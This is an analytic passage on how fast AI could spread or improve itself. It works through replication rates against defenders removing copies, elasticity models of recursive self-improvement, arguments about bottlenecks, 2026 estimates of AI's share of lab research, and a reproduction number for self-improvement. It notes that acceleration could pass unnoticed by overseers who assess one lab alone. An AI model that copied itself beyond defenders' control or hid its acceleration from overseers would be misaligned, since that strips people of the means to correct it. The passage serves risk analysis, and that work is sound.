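Suppose 100 copies of a program are running, each starts 0.3 new copies per day on average, and defenders remove 20 percent of the running copies each day. The population grows by 10 percent a day and reaches about 1,745 after 30 days. If the defenders instead remove 35 percent a day, the same program's population shrinks by 5 percent a day, and about 21 copies remain after 30 days.

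A count of options would not distinguish the two cases on the first day. If each copy can take four actions, the joint count is 200 bits in both. The count describes what the copies could do at one moment or over a chosen horizon, while the growth rate is measured per day and can be negative. A system can also score high on one measure and zero on the other. A simple computer worm that can only copy itself has one possible action, and so 0 bits of options, but may spread quickly. A robot with a million possible actions and no way to copy itself has a growth rate of zero.

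RepliBench doesn't measure a growth rate either. Calculating one from its results would also require knowing how often a copy tries to replicate, how long it survives and how many suitable computers are left. If the 100 copies grew by 10 percent a day, they would fill a million computers in about 97 days, and then the growth would stop.

### When improvement compounds

Copies that spread at a constant rate grow exponentially, because the thousandth copy is as good at copying as the first. Improvement may go faster or slower than this. A better program may be better at finding the next improvement, but the easy improvements come first. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, express the balance between these effects as an elasticity, written ε here. It is the percentage by which the pace of improvement rises when the technology gets 1 percent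 better, with the number of researchers and the amount of hardware held fixed. If ε is constant, the growth law is

dA/dt = k × A^ε

In Cunningham and colleagues' models, A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computation to train a model of the same ability. The growth rate of A is k × A^(ε−1), which falls over time if ε is below 1, stays constant if ε equals 1 and rises if ε is above 1. They call the last case self-sustaining acceleration. The table shows A for three values of ε, starting from A = 1 with k = 1 per year.

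| Time | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 years | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 years | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 2 years | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |
| 10 years | 36 | 22,026 | – |

At ε = 0.5, improvement continues forever, but the growth rate falls from 100 percent a year to 17 percent by year ten. At ε = 1.5, each quadrupling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many occur within two years.

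No real quantity becomes infinite, partly because improvements take time to feed back around the loop. The first quadrupling in the right-hand column takes a year, but the tenth would take 17 hours, which is hardly enough to train and test a new model. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) makes the general point that growth can't reach infinity in a finite time unless the generation time, meaning the time needed to go around the loop once, rapidly approaches zero. Growth can also be faster than exponential and still be finite at every date. If the growth rate started at zero and rose by 1 each year, A would be e^(t²/2) after t years, or about 7 after two years and 3,000 after four.

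In the basic model of AI research, ε is the sum of two effects. One is the direct effect of past progress on new progress, which may be small because ideas get harder to find. The other is a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of its two links. Suppose the direct effect is 0.4, a 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises capability by 0.5 percent, and a 1 percent gain in capability raises the pace of improvement by 0.8 percent. Then ε = 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, and progress slows down unless people add more researchers or chips. If a 1 percent gain in capability instead raises the pace of improvement by 1.4 percent, ε is 1.1 and progress accelerates by itself.

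### The case for diminishing returns

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad doubts that self-improvement would produce sustained explosive growth. He argues that good ideas get harder to find, so each further improvement takes more research. For example, keeping the density of computer chips doubling at a regular pace now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. He adds that the slowest part of a process can hold up the rest, that growth runs into physical limits, and that large increases in hardware have often produced only modest increases in performance. In chess, exponential growth in computing power brought roughly linear gains in playing strength.

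The figures on chip research show that the direct effect of past progress is weak, and Cunningham and colleagues agree, citing estimates well below 1 for industries from agriculture to semiconductors. But human researchers made nearly all of that progress, and denser chips didn't design their successors. The historical record therefore covers only one of the two terms in ε. If AI does the research, the supply of research grows with the technology, which could make up for ideas getting harder to find, depending on how large each effect is. Cunningham and colleagues make the same point against I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. Even fully automated research would not be enough to cause one if returns diminish fast enough.

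Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is stronger. Suppose training a model involves two processes, and AI can improve only the second. The total computation is the sum of what each process needs, so 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂, where A is the overall efficiency and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. If A₁ and A₂ both start at 1, A is 0.5. Making the second process 100 times as efficient raises A to 0.99, and no amount of progress on it could raise A above 1. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They think AI is likely to help more with some parts of model training than with others, and tests of current systems fit this view. Models generally outperform people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimization problem, but they often fail at complex debugging.

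A spurt may also be confined to AI research. A model could become much better at finding faster algorithms without getting better at biology or management, if progress in those fields needs data that nobody has. POWER averages over many goals, so it would hardly register this improvement, even in a version that used the agent's real policy. Yet the improvement might matter most for what comes next, just as an agent with a mediocre score can start the most productive clade.

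### Estimates from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate of whether the loop is strong enough. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and rewrite the condition ε > 1 as

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

They set the return to research, which is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, to 1 because both have roughly tripled each year. The effect of efficiency on capability is about 6.5 in their units. The loop is therefore self-sustaining if one more point on the index raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. They estimate the actual figure at about 9 percent since coding agents arrived, based on engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work. Multiplying the three values gives about 0.6. They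 conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but appears to be getting stronger.

The result is sensitive to the estimate of progress in algorithms, and such estimates range widely. Cunningham and colleagues list one from 2026 in which efficiency grows tenfold a year rather than threefold. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, below their estimate of the actual effect.

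Another of their methods suggests a smaller effect. If labs spend their research money efficiently, the effect of capability on research should equal the share of the budget spent on running AI researchers, multiplied by a number between 0.15 and 0.3. An effect of 9 percent would require a share between 30 and 60 percent. Labs don't publish this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low. It may not stay low, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

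In a note for the testing organization METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say that they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. They don't find the evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks overwhelming. Thorstad's reasons for doubt could therefore still be right, but nobody has yet measured the quantities that would settle the question.

Anthropic has begun to publish a more direct measurement, the share of its own AI research and development that its model Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company looked through internal records and rated the work on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. At AL4, the model completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August 2026, 26 percent of the work was at this level,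 up from less than 1 percent in February. None was at AL5. About 30,000 agents were running at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to rate AI-generated work carries risks.

The index shows that who does the work is changing rapidly, but not how much faster the work goes. If the 26 percent had once taken 26 percent of the time and now took none, while everything else went at its old speed, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The real speedup could be larger, because AI also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because people have to check what it produces. Benchmarks have a similar limitation. On CORE-Bench, which asks a model to reproduce published results from the papers'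 code and data, success rose from roughly 20 percent in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites this as a sign of progress but adds that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development.

Even a reliable measure of speed would not be enough, according to Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. His model has a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic:

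R = χ × a / σ

Here a is how much a gain in capability could raise research productivity, χ is the fraction of that increase that survives testing and reaches the next system, and σ is how much harder the gain makes further progress. Suppose a gain of one unit could raise productivity by 10 percent, 60 percent of the increase survives, and progress becomes 8 percent harder. Then R is 0.75, and the benefit of an improvement fades over successive generations. If better testing let 90 percent through, R would be 1.125 and the benefit would grow.

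Adding researchers or chips speeds up progress in Burtsev's basic model but leaves R unchanged. Capability can therefore rise quickly while R is below 1, and a system's R can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration. The delay between generations also limits how fast an advantage can grow. With R = 2 and a delay of six months, a small lead can at most double every six months, however fast research proceeds in between. If research reaches the limits of its current methods, σ rises and R eventually falls below 1 again.

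Burtsev applies R to a whole system of models, people, computers and procedures rather than to a single agent, and the system can include more than one company. Suppose two labs each have an R of 0.7, and an improvement at either one also produces 0.5 of an improvement at the other, through published papers, shared software or staff who change jobs. Each improvement then produces 1.2 further improvements across the two labs, so improvements grow, but an overseer who assessed either lab alone would find an R of 0.7.
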